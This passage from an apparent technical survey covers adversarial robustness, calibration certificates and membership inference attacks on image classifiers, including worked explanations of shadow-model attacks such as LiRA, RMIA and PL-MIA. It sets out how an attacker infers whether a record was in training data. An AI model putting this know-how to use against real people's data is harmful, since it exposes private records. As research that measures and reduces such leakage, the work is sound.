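where λ = (1 − size of change / limit)¹⁰. With ten classes, a change of a tenth of the limit gives λ = 0.35 and a target of 0.41 for the true class. At half the limit, λ is about 0.001 and the target is almost uniform. The hope is that the network will also be unsure about larger changes and other kinds of change that it never met in training.

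Each network was tested with seven kinds of attack, most of which maximised confidence in a wrong class, using up to 50 restarts and 5,000 steps. For each image, the most confident wrong answer from any attack was kept. The table gives the error rate after rejection, using the same threshold rule as before. The networks were trained on attacks with the limits in the table's first three rows, and Euclidean attacks were used only in testing.

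| Attack | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Confidence-calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 per value | 100% | 1.7% | 7.4% |
| SVHN, 0.03 per value | 99.9% | 56.0% | 39.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.03 per value | 100% | 62.7% | 68.4% |
| MNIST, Euclidean distance 3 | 100% | 81.5% | 0.3% |
| SVHN, Euclidean distance 2 | 100% | 99.4% | 29.0% |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean distance 2 | 100% | 98.4% | 52.2% |

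The method was better than adversarial training against the attacks used in training only on SVHN, but it did better against the unfamiliar Euclidean attacks and was more accurate on clean images. On CIFAR-10, its error without an attack or a threshold was 10.1%, compared with 16.6% for adversarial training. But of the CIFAR-10 images that could pass the confidence threshold, more than half could still pass it with a wrong class.

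The true error rates could be higher. On SVHN, the best single attack on the confidence-calibrated network produced an error of 23.6%, and all the attacks together produced 39.1%. For the adversarially trained network, the figures were 52.1% and 56.0%. Stutz and colleagues interpret the larger gap for their network as evidence that it is harder to attack. The gap also means that the result depends heavily on how many attacks one tries, as it did for the networks trained with logit squeezing.

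### Certified limits on confidence and calibration

A certificate is a guarantee that holds for every change within a limit, whatever attack produces it. Emde and colleagues start from randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and combines the results. For each image, it gives a Euclidean radius within which the predicted class can't change, and a range within which the confidence must stay. (These guarantees are statistical, with a small chance of error, because the number of noisy copies is finite.)

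These ranges set an upper limit on the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for a correct prediction, 0 for a wrong one). The worst case is when every correct prediction has the lowest confidence in its range and every wrong prediction has the highest.

The same choice doesn't always give the worst ECE, because overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel within a bin. Suppose one correct prediction can have any confidence from 0.6 to 0.8 and one wrong prediction any confidence from 0.4 to 0.6. The Brier score is worst when both are at 0.6. They then share a bin with an accuracy of 0.5 and an average confidence of 0.6, so the ECE is only 0.1. Moving the wrong prediction down to 0.4 puts it in a separate bin. Each confidence is then 0.4 away from its outcome, so the ECE is 0.4.

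Finding the worst ECE therefore means choosing a bin and a confidence for every prediction. Emde and colleagues solve this problem approximately. Their solution may be lower than the true maximum, so it isn't a strict upper limit, and they call it an approximate certificate.

For adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, the worst expected calibration error (ECE) found rose from 10.9% at a radius of 0.05 to 49.3% at 0.5 and 56.4% at 1.0. Training on examples chosen to harm calibration reduced the error to 41.3% at 0.5 and 47.1% at 1.0, but on ImageNet it improved results by only 1–2%. Even a radius of 1.0 is modest, since changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR image by 8/255 moves it a Euclidean distance of 1.74.

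*CalCErt* works with any trained classifier whose gradients are available and needs no smoothing. For each confidence bin, it adds three terms:

calibration error on clean images + allowance for sampling error + L × R

R is the largest permitted change, and L is meant to be the fastest rate at which confidence can change. The sampling allowance is large for small bins, about 0.14 for a bin of 100 images. The main weakness is that the method estimates L from the gradient at the clean image alone. Because of curvature, this estimate could be far too low, especially for very confident predictions, so the method doesn't prove the resulting figure.

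In tests on 11 collections of medical images, the bound held for 90–99% of bins with the two smaller vision transformers when the test data resembled the data used to compute it. But it was loose, differing from the actual calibration error by an average of 0.32 to 0.50. For a ResNet-18 on three collections whose test images differed from the training data, the bound held for only 23–57% of bins. These tests used random noise and four attacks designed to change the predicted class, at a Euclidean distance of 0.1. None of the attacks targeted calibration, so the tests don't show how well the bound would hold against one that did.

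### Volatility in Certainty

Instead of judging each input separately, a system could look for unusual patterns across many outputs. Hemmati, Ahmari and colleagues (2025), in *Volatility in Certainty (VC)*, proposed a score for this that needs no labels. For each image in a batch, one takes the difference between the two largest probabilities, which the paper calls the logit margin although it uses probabilities. One then sorts these differences from smallest to largest, δ₁ to δₙ, and computes

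VC = average of [ log(δₖ₊₁ / δₖ) ]²

over the middle 60% of the sorted list. A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. Neighbouring differences of 0.2 and 0.4 contribute 0.48 to the average, while differences of 0.98 and 0.99 contribute only 0.0001. The score also tends to fall as the batch grows, because neighbours in a longer list are closer together, so only batches of similar size are comparable.

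Hemmati and colleagues replaced between 0% and 100% of the images in batches of 1,000 with adversarial examples. The logarithm of VC rose as accuracy fell, with a correlation of about −0.94 for two MNIST networks and −0.89 for a CIFAR-10 network. Replacing 5% of the images was enough for a statistically significant change. Strong correlations are expected because the batches differed mainly in their share of adversarial examples, which affects both accuracy and VC.

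All the adversarial examples came from a one-step attack that did not take VC into account. An attacker who maximised confidence in a wrong class could bring most of the differences close to 1. The ratios of those differences would then also be close to 1, and VC would be low, as it is for a batch of clean images that the network classifies confidently and correctly.

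## How does confidence reveal that an example was in the training data?

Training makes a model more confident about the examples in its training data than about similar examples outside it. A membership attacker looks for this difference, usually in the model's confidence in the true class, without altering any example.

### Why training keeps raising confidence

For a linear classifier with two classes and a training example x from the first class, the score is s = w·x, the confidence is p = 1 / (1 + exp(−s)), and the cross-entropy loss is log(1 + exp(−s)). The classifier classifies x correctly once s is above 0, but the loss keeps falling as s increases. It is 0.13 at a score of 2, 0.007 at 5 and 0.000045 at 10, and it never reaches zero.

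One step of gradient descent on x, with learning rate η, adds η(1 − p)x to the weights. The score of x itself rises by

η(1 − p) × (x·x)

and the score of any other example x′ changes by

η(1 − p) × (x·x′)

With a learning rate of 0.1, a confidence of 0.9 and x·x = 100, the score of x rises by 1. The score of a very similar photograph, with x·x′ = 90, rises by 0.9, and that of a photograph with little in common, with x·x′ = 5, rises by 0.05. At a confidence of 0.99, all three gains are ten times smaller but still positive.

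The classifier can therefore become confident about a non-member only by training on examples that resemble it. Training on similar examples also raises a member's score, and each update on the member itself raises it further. Deep networks aren't linear, but a similar asymmetry arises in them.

In *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models*, Song and Mittal (2020) attacked a network that sorts shoppers into 100 purchasing styles, at two points in its training. When the network classified 92.9% of its training examples correctly, an attack based on its confidence correctly guessed whether an example was in the training data 59.2% of the time. When training accuracy reached 99.8%, the attack was correct 67.1% of the time. The attack became more accurate while the network's accuracy on test data was still improving, from 76.4% to 80.9%.

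### From correct answers to trained attack models

The simplest attack uses the model's predicted label, not its confidence, and counts an example as a member if that label is correct. With equal numbers of members and non-members, the attack's accuracy is the average of the model's training accuracy and test error. For the fully trained shopping network, that is (99.8% + 19.1%) / 2, or 59.5%. The attack can't distinguish between members and non-members when the model classifies both correctly.

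An attacker can separate some members of the training data from non-members by calling an example a member if its true-class confidence is above a chosen threshold. Suppose 80% of members and 55% of non-members are above the threshold. Out of 100 members and 100 non-members, the attacker is right about 80 members and 45 non-members, an accuracy of 125/200, or 62.5%. The attacker's advantage, which is the share of members above the threshold minus the share of non-members above it, is 0.80 − 0.55 = 0.25.

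The attacker can choose the threshold by training a shadow model, whose members are known, and taking the value that best separates those members from non-members. Song and Mittal chose a separate threshold for each class, because a model may be more confident about some classes than others. Using separate thresholds raised the attack's accuracy on Texas hospital records from 64.7% to 67.8%.

Entropy is another possible score, since training pushes the output for a member towards a single class. But entropy doesn't depend on the correct label. A model that puts all its probability on the right class has an entropy of 0, and so does one that puts all of it on a wrong class, although such a mistake is strong evidence of a non-member. Song and Mittal's modified entropy corrects this:

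−(1 − p) log p − Σ pᵢ log(1 − pᵢ)

where p is the true-class confidence and the sum runs over the other classes. It is 0 for a fully confident correct prediction and infinite for a fully confident wrong one. With probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, the ordinary entropy is 0.52 whichever class is correct. The modified entropy is 0.04 if the first class is correct and 3.5 if the second is.

Song and Mittal describe a more elaborate attack that Shokri and colleagues used in 2017. The attacker trains several shadow models and records each model's outputs on its own training and test examples. The attacker labels these outputs "member" or "non-member" and uses them to train a set of attack networks, one per class, which then classify the target model's outputs. The attacker does not have to decide in advance which feature of the output indicates membership.

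The table compares the accuracy of these attacks on four models. The figures for attack networks come from earlier papers that Song and Mittal re-examined.

| Data | Training / test accuracy | Correctness | Confidence | Entropy | Modified entropy | Attack network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping records | 99.8% / 80.9% | 59.5% | 67.1% | 65.7% | 67.1% | 67.6% |
| Hospital records | 81.0% / 52.3% | 64.4% | 67.8% | 60.2% | 67.7% | 63.0% |
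| Location check-ins | 100% / 60.7% | 68.7% | 76.3% | 61.6% | 78.1% | 81.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100% / 83.0% | 58.5% | 73.7% | 73.3% | 73.6% | 67.7% |

On the hospital and location data, ordinary entropy did worse than just checking whether the model's answer was right. Modified entropy was about as good as confidence. The attack network did clearly better only on the location data. Song and Mittal suggest that such networks can miss leakage that a threshold finds if their settings, such as the number of layers, are poorly chosen.

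Song and Mittal compared the confidence-threshold attack on three models with an attack that can also see the target model's parameters and gradients. The attack with this extra access was less than one percentage point more accurate on the hospital records (68.3%) and CIFAR-100 (74.3%), and about six points more accurate on the shopping records (73.4%).

### Leakage and the generalisation gap

The generalisation gap is a model's average loss on new data minus its average loss on its training data. Yeom and colleagues showed that for one particular attack, this gap determines the advantage exactly. They assume that the loss always lies between 0 and some limit B, and that members and new examples come from the same source. The attack computes an example's loss and calls it a non-member with probability loss / B. It therefore flags members at an average rate of 1 − (average training loss)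 / B, and new examples at an average rate of 1 − (average test loss) / B. Subtracting gives

advantage = (average test loss − average training loss) / B

where the averages also run over possible training sets.

If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, B is 1 and the attack is the same as the correctness attack. Its advantage is training accuracy minus test accuracy, which is 0.189 for the shopping network.

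Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so the formula applies only if someone caps it. Counting every confidence below 0.0001 as 0.0001 caps the loss at B = 9.2. With an average loss of 0.05 on training data and 0.60 on test data, the advantage is (0.60 − 0.05) / 9.2, or about 0.06. The formula gives the advantage of one crude attack, so a well-placed threshold might do much better on the same model.

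Yeom and colleagues also analysed a better-informed attack on regression models, which predict a number instead of a class. They assumed that errors on training data and on new data each follow a bell curve centred on zero, and that the attacker knows the width of both curves. If errors on new data are typically twice as large as those on training data, the advantage is 0.32.

A small gap doesn't guarantee privacy either. Yeom and colleagues described a malicious training program that uses a secret key to compute a partner input and label from each training example, then trains the model on both the original and the partner. An accomplice with the key can compute the partner of any example and check whether the model gives it the matching label. With ten classes and three keys, a non-member passes all three checks by chance about once in a thousand times. Yeom and colleagues trained image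 networks this way and found that the accomplice could recover membership with little loss of accuracy in the networks.

Models trained without any intent to leak membership can also leak very different amounts at the same gap between training and test accuracy. Carlini and colleagues measured this gap for CIFAR-10 networks with various designs and training settings. Networks with larger gaps tended to leak more, but at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, an attack could identify a hundred times the share of members in some networks as in others with the same gap. More accurate networks also tended to leak more.

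### Why one threshold for every example fails

A model can have a confidence of 0.99 on an ordinary photograph of a car that it never trained on, because its training data contains many similar photographs. The same confidence is therefore weaker evidence of membership for some examples than for others, but a single threshold applies the same cutoff to all of them.

Carlini and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a ResNet that they trained on half of CIFAR-10, with standard measures against overfitting. The model classified 92% of test images correctly, and a single loss threshold predicted membership with 60% accuracy. The attack should be most reliable at finding members among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, but only 48% of those were members. The 1% with the highest loss were all non-members. The threshold was therefore good at ruling out membership but almost useless for establishing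 it. At every false-positive rate below 20%, it did no better than chance at finding members.

To see what a single loss threshold misses, researchers trained 1,024 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10 and compared each image's loss in the networks that had trained on it with its loss in those that hadn't. Images differed in how well the networks did without training on them and, separately, in how well the networks could fit them when they were included. One image might have a high loss when left out and a very low one when included, while another might have a fairly low loss that training on it hardly reduced, so no single threshold suits both.

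Choosing one threshold per class doesn't solve this. Carlini and colleagues found that it raised the AUROC slightly but didn't help at low false-positive rates.

### LiRA, step by step

LiRA replaces the question "Is this confidence high?" with "Is this confidence more typical of models that trained on this example or of models that didn't?" The reasoning comes from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics. For any permitted false-positive rate, the test that catches the most members is one that sets a threshold on the ratio

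(likelihood of the observed model if the example was in the training data) / (likelihood if it wasn't)

Nobody can compute the likelihood of an entire neural network, so LiRA considers only the network's confidence in the example's true class.

The attacker first trains many shadow models on random samples of similar data, about half of which include the example. The attacker converts each shadow model's confidence p in the true class to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), so that 0.99 becomes 4.6 and 0.9999 becomes 9.2. The attacker then fits one bell curve, with mean μ_in and standard deviation σ_in, to the values from the models trained on the example, and another, with μ_out and σ_out, to the values from the rest. Finally, the attacker queries the target model on the example, converts its confidence to log-odds, and divides the height of the "in" curve at that value by the height of the "out"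 curve.

Suppose both standard deviations are 1. For an unusual photograph, the shadow models average 6 with the photograph and 3 without it, and the target model's log-odds are 5, a confidence of 0.993. The ratio is

exp(−(5 − 6)² / 2) / exp(−(5 − 3)² / 2) = 0.607 / 0.135 ≈ 4.5

For a typical photograph, the averages are 9 with it and 8.8 without it, and the target model's log-odds are 9, a confidence of 0.9999. The ratio is

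exp(0) / exp(−(9 − 8.8)² / 2) = 1 / 0.980 ≈ 1.02

If members and non-members are equally common, the unusual photograph has about an 82% chance of being a member, and the typical one has a chance of barely more than 50%. A confidence threshold would rank the typical photograph as the more likely member.

When both standard deviations are 1, the logarithm of the ratio simplifies to

(μ_in − μ_out) × (observed value − midpoint of the two means)

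The first factor is how much training on the example usually changes its log-odds. For the typical photograph, this change is 0.2, so even log-odds of 12 would raise the ratio to just 1.9.

The same shadow models can serve for every example because each model is trained on a random half of the examples. Carlini and colleagues used 256 models for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. With fewer than 64, the standard deviations estimated for individual examples became unreliable, and estimating one standard deviation shared by all examples worked better.

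LiRA, the attack Carlini and colleagues published in 2021, identified far more members than earlier attacks at a low false-positive rate. At a rate of 0.1%, it identified 8.4% of members on CIFAR-10 and 27.6% on CIFAR-100. A single loss threshold identified 0.0% on both, and the trained attack networks of Shokri and colleagues identified 0.3% and 1.6%. The gap in average accuracy was much smaller, with LiRA at 63.8% and the loss threshold at 59.4% on CIFAR-10.

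Carlini and colleagues also added LiRA's parts one at a time. Setting a separate threshold for each CIFAR-10 image raised the share of members identified from 0.0% to 1.7%. Switching to log-odds raised it to 1.9%, and fitting bell curves raised it to 5.6%. The rest of the gain came from also querying the target model with mirrored and slightly shifted copies of each image, since training had used such copies. All these figures are for an attacker who has suitable data and a good idea of how the target was trained.

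An offline version avoids training new models for each example by using only shadow models that exclude it. It measures how far the target's confidence is above what those models would give. For the unusual photograph, the target's confidence is two standard deviations above the "out" mean, higher than 97.7% of such models would be expected to score. For the typical photograph, it is 0.2 standard deviations above, higher than 58%. Carlini and colleagues reported that, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, this version identified at most a fifth fewer members than the full version.

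Others could not reproduce that result. Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2023), in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, ran the published code on CIFAR-10 and got an AUROC of 0.55 for the offline version with 127 shadow models, compared with 0.72 for the full attack with 254. They note that two earlier papers also found the offline version much weaker than originally reported.

### Comparing an example with known non-members

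Zarifzadeh and colleagues wanted an attack that works with very few shadow models. Their method, RMIA, divides the target model's confidence in an example by the average confidence that the shadow models give it. It does the same for a large number of random examples z that were not in the target's training data, and compares the two:

(confidence in x / average confidence in x) / (confidence in z / average confidence in z)

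The membership score is the share of these comparisons in which the result is at least γ, a number of 1 or more that the attacker chooses. Suppose the target model gives an image a confidence of 0.90 and the shadow models average 0.60, a ratio of 1.5. A typical non-member might have 0.99 and 0.98, a ratio of 1.01. Dividing 1.5 by 1.01 gives 1.49, so this comparison counts toward the image's score at γ = 1. If 97% of the image's comparisons count and the cut-off is 95%, RMIA classifies it as a member. With this cut-off and γ = 1, the expected false-positive rate is 5%, because the score is a percentile among non-members.

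With one shadow model on CIFAR-10, RMIA had an AUROC of 0.686, compared with 0.532 for offline LiRA. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, RMIA identified 1.19% of members and offline LiRA identified 0.48%. With 254 shadow models, the full versions of the two attacks had almost the same AUROC, about 0.72. RMIA's main benefit is therefore that it needs less compute. It needs only an average for each example, whereas LiRA must also estimate how widely the log-odds vary.

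Zarifzadeh and colleagues attribute part of RMIA's power to the comparisons. Within one target model, however, comparing every example with the same non-members can't reorder them, at least with a single query per example, because an example with a higher ratio always wins at least as many comparisons. The comparisons do put the scores on a scale that makes the false-positive rate easy to set. Many comparisons are needed, because 25 allow only 26 different scores and many examples tie. In one test, the AUROC was 0.587 with 25 comparisons, 0.683 with 2,500 and 0.692 with 25,000.

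Dividing the target model's confidence by the shadow models' average also loses information when both are near 1. If that average is 0.98, the ratio can't exceed about 1.02, even if the target model's log-odds are 9.2, compared with 3.9 at a confidence of 0.98.

Niu, Yun and colleagues (2026) return to LiRA's ratio in *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios*, partly for this reason. They emphasise that training on an example tends to make a model's confidence in it less variable as well as higher. Suppose the mean log-odds are 5 whether or not the model trained on the example, but the standard deviation is 0.5 if it did and 1 if it didn't. An observed value of 5 then gives a ratio of 2 in favour of membership, even though training has not raised the average. An observed value of 7 gives a ratio of about 0.005, which is strong evidence against membership despite the higher confidence.

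The PL-MIA attack computes the logarithm of LiRA's ratio for the example and for many known non-members, then takes the difference between the example's value and each non-member's. It converts each difference into a p-value, the probability that two non-members would differ by at least that much in that direction. It then averages tan(π(0.5 − p)) over all the comparisons. A p-value of 0.4 contributes 0.3 and one of 0.001 contributes 318, so a few very strong comparisons can decide the result, whereas RMIA would count each as a single win.

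The table gives Niu and colleagues' results with 254 shadow models, averaged over ten target models. The columns headed "members found" show the share of members an attack identified without flagging any non-members in the test.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, AUROC | CIFAR-10, members found | CIFAR-100, AUROC | CIFAR-100, members found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One loss threshold | 0.582 | 0.0% | 0.771 | 0.0% |
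| LiRA | 0.721 | 2.0% | 0.915 | 7.6% |
| RMIA | 0.722 | 2.8% | 0.910 | 10.4% |
| PL-MIA | 0.725 | 3.4% | 0.921 | 13.2% |

Niu and colleagues report a gain of more than 25% relative to the best earlier attack. The absolute gain is 0.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.8 on CIFAR-100, about as large as the standard deviation across target models.

The source of the improvement isn't entirely clear. In Niu and colleagues' tests, adding comparisons with non-members to LiRA's ratio raised the share of CIFAR-10 members found from 1.96% to 3.32%, and the p-values added only another 0.11 points. But as in RMIA, a fixed set of comparisons can't change the order of the examples. Niu and colleagues' theory also predicts no gain in power from this step when training leaves the variability unchanged. Other details may be responsible, such as how each attack combines the results for mirrored and shifted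 copies of an image.

PL-MIA also needs many shadow models. With only four shadow models on CIFAR-100, its AUROC was 0.68, compared with 0.90 for RMIA and 0.88 for LiRA. Pooling the variance estimates across altered copies of each image raised PL-MIA's AUROC to 0.86.

The same signal appears in models that are not neural networks. Niu and colleagues used PL-MIA to attack boosted decision trees trained on the shopping records. These models add up the outputs of many small trees. The attack worked better when the trees were deeper. Its AUROC rose from 0.944 with trees at most three levels deep to 0.991 with trees up to seven levels deep, and the share of members it found without a false alarm rose from 3.3% to 21.9%.

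### Which examples leak most

The examples most at risk are those on which a model does badly unless it has trained on them. Carlini and colleagues tested this by adding 1,000 unusual images to the 50,000 in CIFAR-10's training set and measuring, for each one,

|μ_in − μ_out| / (σ_in + σ_out)

The unusual photograph in the worked example above would score 1.5 and the typical one 0.1. Ordinary CIFAR-10 images scored close to 0. On average, scores were higher for ImageNet images of the same classes, higher still for CIFAR-100 images with random CIFAR-10 labels, and highest for CIFAR-10 images with random labels. If someone labels a photograph of a cat "truck", the other cats in the training data make the model less confident in that label, so high confidence in "truck" almost certainly comes from training on the photograph itself.

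Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Dynamics of Membership Privacy in Deep Learning*, followed individual images through training. They trained image networks for 400 passes over the data, saved them every ten passes, and ran LiRA on each saved version with 20 shadow models. For each image, they took the rate at which the attack flagged it as training data in models that had trained on it, and subtracted the rate in models that hadn't.

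Images that were hard to learn leaked the most about their membership in the training data. In the smallest network, the attack's advantage over random guessing had a correlation of 0.41 with how long the network took to learn an image consistently. Its correlation with epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty that comes from having seen too little relevant data, was 0.51. The size of an image's gradient was almost uncorrelated with its vulnerability. Harder datasets and larger networks also leaked more. On MNIST, most images stayed close to the level of random guessing throughout, while on CIFAR-10 many moved away from it.

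More than 70% of the images that were vulnerable at the end of training showed signs of it early, by pass 150. Chen and colleagues identified these images by adding up all the changes in their advantage so far, whether upward or downward. With only 20 shadow models, random measurement errors also add to that total, perhaps most for the hard images whose confidence varies most from model to model. The finding that hard images leak more agrees with Carlini and colleagues' results, but the exact timing is less certain, and the experiments covered only images.

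## How far can a membership verdict be relied on?

An attack that rarely flags non-members can still be wrong about most of the people it flags, if few of the people it tests are members. The positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged examples that really are members, depends on the true-positive rate (TPR), the false-positive rate (FPR) and the base rate π, which is the share of members among all the candidates:

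PPV = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

### Base rates

Suppose an attack flags 1% of members and 0.1% of non-members, and someone runs it on 100,000 people.

| Members among the candidates | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 (half) | 500 | 50 | 91% |
| 10,000 (a tenth) | 100 | 90 | 53% |
| 1,000 (a hundredth) | 10 | 99 | 9% |

In all three rows, a flag multiplies the odds of membership by TPR / FPR, which is 10, so the PPV depends on the base rate. Reaching a PPV of 95% from a base rate of 10% means raising the odds from 1:9 to 19:1, which requires a TPR 171 times the FPR. From a base rate of 1%, the TPR would have to be 1,881 times the FPR. That is impossible at an FPR of 0.1%, because the TPR would have to exceed 100%.

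The same arithmetic applies to a single example. The unusual photograph in the earlier LiRA calculation had a likelihood ratio of 4.5, which gave it an 82% chance of being a member when half the candidates were members. If only 10% of the candidates were members, the chance would be 33%, and if only 1% were, it would be 4%.

The right base rate depends on how the attacker chooses candidates. It is far below 1% for an attacker searching a whole city for the patients of one clinic. It may be 50% or more if the attacker already knows that a person attended the clinic, but then the attacker has less to learn. Most published tests assume 50%.

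### LiRA on models that overfit less

LiRA is still the main benchmark for attacks that use shadow models, according to *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026). *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) examines how well LiRA works when the target model's owner has taken ordinary steps against overfitting and the attacker can't see the model's training data.

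The experiments used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, the shopping records, and GTSRB, a set of about 52,000 photographs of traffic signs. For each training recipe, 256 models were trained, each on a random half of the data. Each model in turn was the target, and the other 255 served as shadow models.

The baseline recipe matched the one in Carlini and colleagues' original tests. For CIFAR images, the regularised recipe varied the training images more by rotating them, shifting their colours and pasting in patches of other images. It also switched off a random tenth of the network's units at each training step and doubled the penalty on large weights. A third recipe added transfer learning, which starts from a network already trained on ImageNet and adapts it briefly to the new data.

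The table gives each recipe's loss ratio (test loss divided by training loss) and LiRA's results with the most favourable thresholds, chosen from the target's own scores.

| Data | Recipe | Loss ratio | Test accuracy | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Baseline | 71.0 | 93.6% | 10.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Regularised | 1.88 | 94.1% | 2.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | With transfer learning | 1.36 | 97.0% | 0.5% |
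| CIFAR-100 | Baseline | 10.2 | 69.3% | 15.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Regularised | 1.50 | 68.2% | 3.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | With transfer learning | 1.84 | 83.6% | 2.4% |
| Traffic signs | Baseline | 1.37 | 98.7% | 0.3% |
| Traffic signs | With transfer learning | 1.01 | 98.9% | 0.1% |
| Shopping records | Baseline | 1.70 | 94.9% | 4.5% |
| Shopping records | Regularised | 1.22 | 93.2% | 0.8% |

On CIFAR-10, LiRA found about a quarter as many members after regularisation and a twentieth as many with transfer learning, while test accuracy rose. On CIFAR-100 and the shopping records, regularisation alone lowered accuracy by one or two percentage points. A single global threshold found only 0.1% of members on the baseline CIFAR-10 models, no better than chance at a 0.1% false-positive rate.

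Most of the drop with transfer learning seems to come from the pretraining, rather than from the different network design that transfer learning also involved. When a pretrained network used the original design, LiRA found only 0.8% of CIFAR-10 members.

### What the loss ratio measures

The CIFAR-10 loss ratio fell from 71 to 1.88 almost entirely because the regularised networks were less confident about their training images. Their average training loss was 0.135, compared with 0.003 for the baseline, which corresponds to a typical true-class confidence of 0.87 instead of 0.997. Test loss rose slightly, from 0.227 to 0.254, and typical confidence on new images fell from 0.80 to 0.78. Regularisation therefore roughly halved the confidence gap between members and non-members.

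This change barely shows in accuracy. Training accuracy exceeded test accuracy by 6.3 percentage points in the baseline networks and by 4.7 points in the regularised ones. A developer who checked only accuracy could easily conclude that the two training methods leaked about equally.

Across 41 training configurations, Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues found that LiRA's success rose with the loss ratio, and that models with ratios below 2 were much less vulnerable. They suggest that developers use the ratio to monitor privacy risk, since they can compute it without running an attack.

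The ratio is a better guide to changes in one model than to differences between datasets. The baseline CIFAR-10 networks had a ratio seven times that of the CIFAR-100 networks, but LiRA identified fewer of the CIFAR-10 networks' members. The shopping model leaked more at a ratio of 1.70 than the regularised CIFAR-10 networks did at 1.88. Even within CIFAR-100, transfer learning raised the ratio but made the attack less successful.

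Very large ratios also exaggerate differences, because the training loss in the denominator is close to zero. In a separate series of CIFAR-10 tests, one recipe had a training loss of 0.0004 and a ratio of 714, and another had a training loss of 0.008 and a ratio of 26. Typical confidence on training images was above 0.99 for both, and the attack found 8.5% of members with the first recipe and 5.9% with the second. A network with far too large a weight penalty had a ratio of 1.00 and no measurable leakage, but it classified only 19% of test images correctly. Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues therefore advise reading the ratio together with test loss and accuracy.

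### Setting a threshold without the target's data

A real attacker doesn't know which examples the target was trained on, so they can't find the threshold that gives an FPR of exactly 0.1%. Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues instead gave the attacker the median of the thresholds that achieved the intended rate on the other 255 models. The table shows the PPV on CIFAR-10, averaged over all 256 targets.

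| Intended FPR | Recipe | TPR | PPV, half members | PPV, a tenth | PPV, a hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Baseline | 10.2% | 99.0% | 91.9% | 51.2% |
| 0.1% | Regularised | 2.8% | 95.4% | 72.8% | 21.6% |
| 0.1% | With transfer learning | 0.56% | 83.8% | 37.3% | 5.2% |
| 0.001% | Baseline | 4.0% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 94.7% |
| 0.001% | Regularised | 0.22% | 98.4% | 90.9% | 66.5% |
| 0.001% | With transfer learning | 0.08% | 91.5% | 70.8% | 49.1% |

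For the baseline networks, setting the threshold without the target's scores made almost no difference at the 0.1% level. The median threshold produced an actual FPR of 0.101%. At a base rate of 10%, its PPV was 91.9%, compared with 92.0% for the target's own threshold. The low PPV at a base rate of 1% is therefore due to the base rate, not a badly placed threshold.

Thresholds transferred less well between regularised networks. At an intended rate of 0.001%, the actual FPR averaged 0.033%, with a standard deviation of 0.466 percentage points. One target with an FPR of about 7.5%, among 255 with FPRs near zero, would produce similar figures. The attack may therefore have worked as intended on nearly every network and failed badly on one or a few. An attacker with only one target could not directly tell whether it was one of the failures.

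When the threshold came from the target's own scores, the PPV at the 0.001% level was 100% for every recipe and base rate. This is an artefact of the sample size. Each model had about 25,000 non-members, and 0.001% of 25,000 is a quarter of an image, so the threshold had to be high enough to exclude every non-member in the test. The attack could still make mistakes on a larger population.

The attacker could also have used a better version of LiRA against the regularised networks. The figures above come from the version that estimates a separate standard deviation for each image. Using one standard deviation for all images raised the TPR at the 0.001% level from 0.22% to 0.64%, and the PPV at a base rate of one tenth from 90.9% to 96.7%. With transfer learning, the PPV rose from 70.8% to 83.5%. Regularisation still weakened the attack a great deal, but some of the unreliability came from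 estimating a separate standard deviation for each image.

In another respect, the tests favoured the attacker because the shadow models shared the target's design, training procedure and data source. *A Simple Presentation of Robust Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) notes that attacks learned from shadow models are fitted to one data distribution and one training algorithm. An attacker who guesses either one wrong may get a false-positive rate far from the intended one.

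A verdict can also be wrong if someone has tampered with the example. Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* that slight alterations can make non-members look like members.

### Retraining the model

Before releasing a model, a developer might use LiRA to find the training examples that need protection. This works only if the attack picks out roughly the same examples each time the developer trains the model. Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-10 procedure 12 times with the same settings and different random seeds, training 256 new models in each run. They counted an image as flagged in a run if LiRA correctly identified it as a member of at least one model.

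At an intended false positive rate of 0.001%, LiRA flagged 4,833 different images over the 12 runs, but only 367 of them (7.6%) in every run. At 0.1%, it flagged 18,132 different images, of which 2,748 (15.2%) were flagged in every run. Changing the training settings, the network design or the use of transfer learning reduced the overlap further, to 2.5% across four different configurations.

However, agreement among 12 runs is a strict test. If the attack had an 80% chance of flagging each image in each run, all 12 runs would flag only 7% of the images. Pairs of runs agreed more often, with an average of 954 images flagged by both runs out of 2,142 flagged by either. An average run therefore flagged about 1,550 images. A second run flagged 62% of these again, and all 12 runs flagged 24%. A single run can give a developer a useful list of exposed images, but it will miss many that another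 run would have found.

LiRA's ranking was more stable than its yes-or-no verdicts. Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues scored each image by how far its likelihood ratio typically rose when models trained on it. Over all 50,000 images, the rankings from two runs had an average correlation of 0.83. The top 500 images in one run included 330 of the top 500 in another, and 134 images were in the top 500 in all 12 runs. About 90% of the images that dropped out of the top 500 (the top 1%) stayed within the top 6%. A developer who wants to protect the most exposed images should therefore protect a wider group than the top of one ranking.

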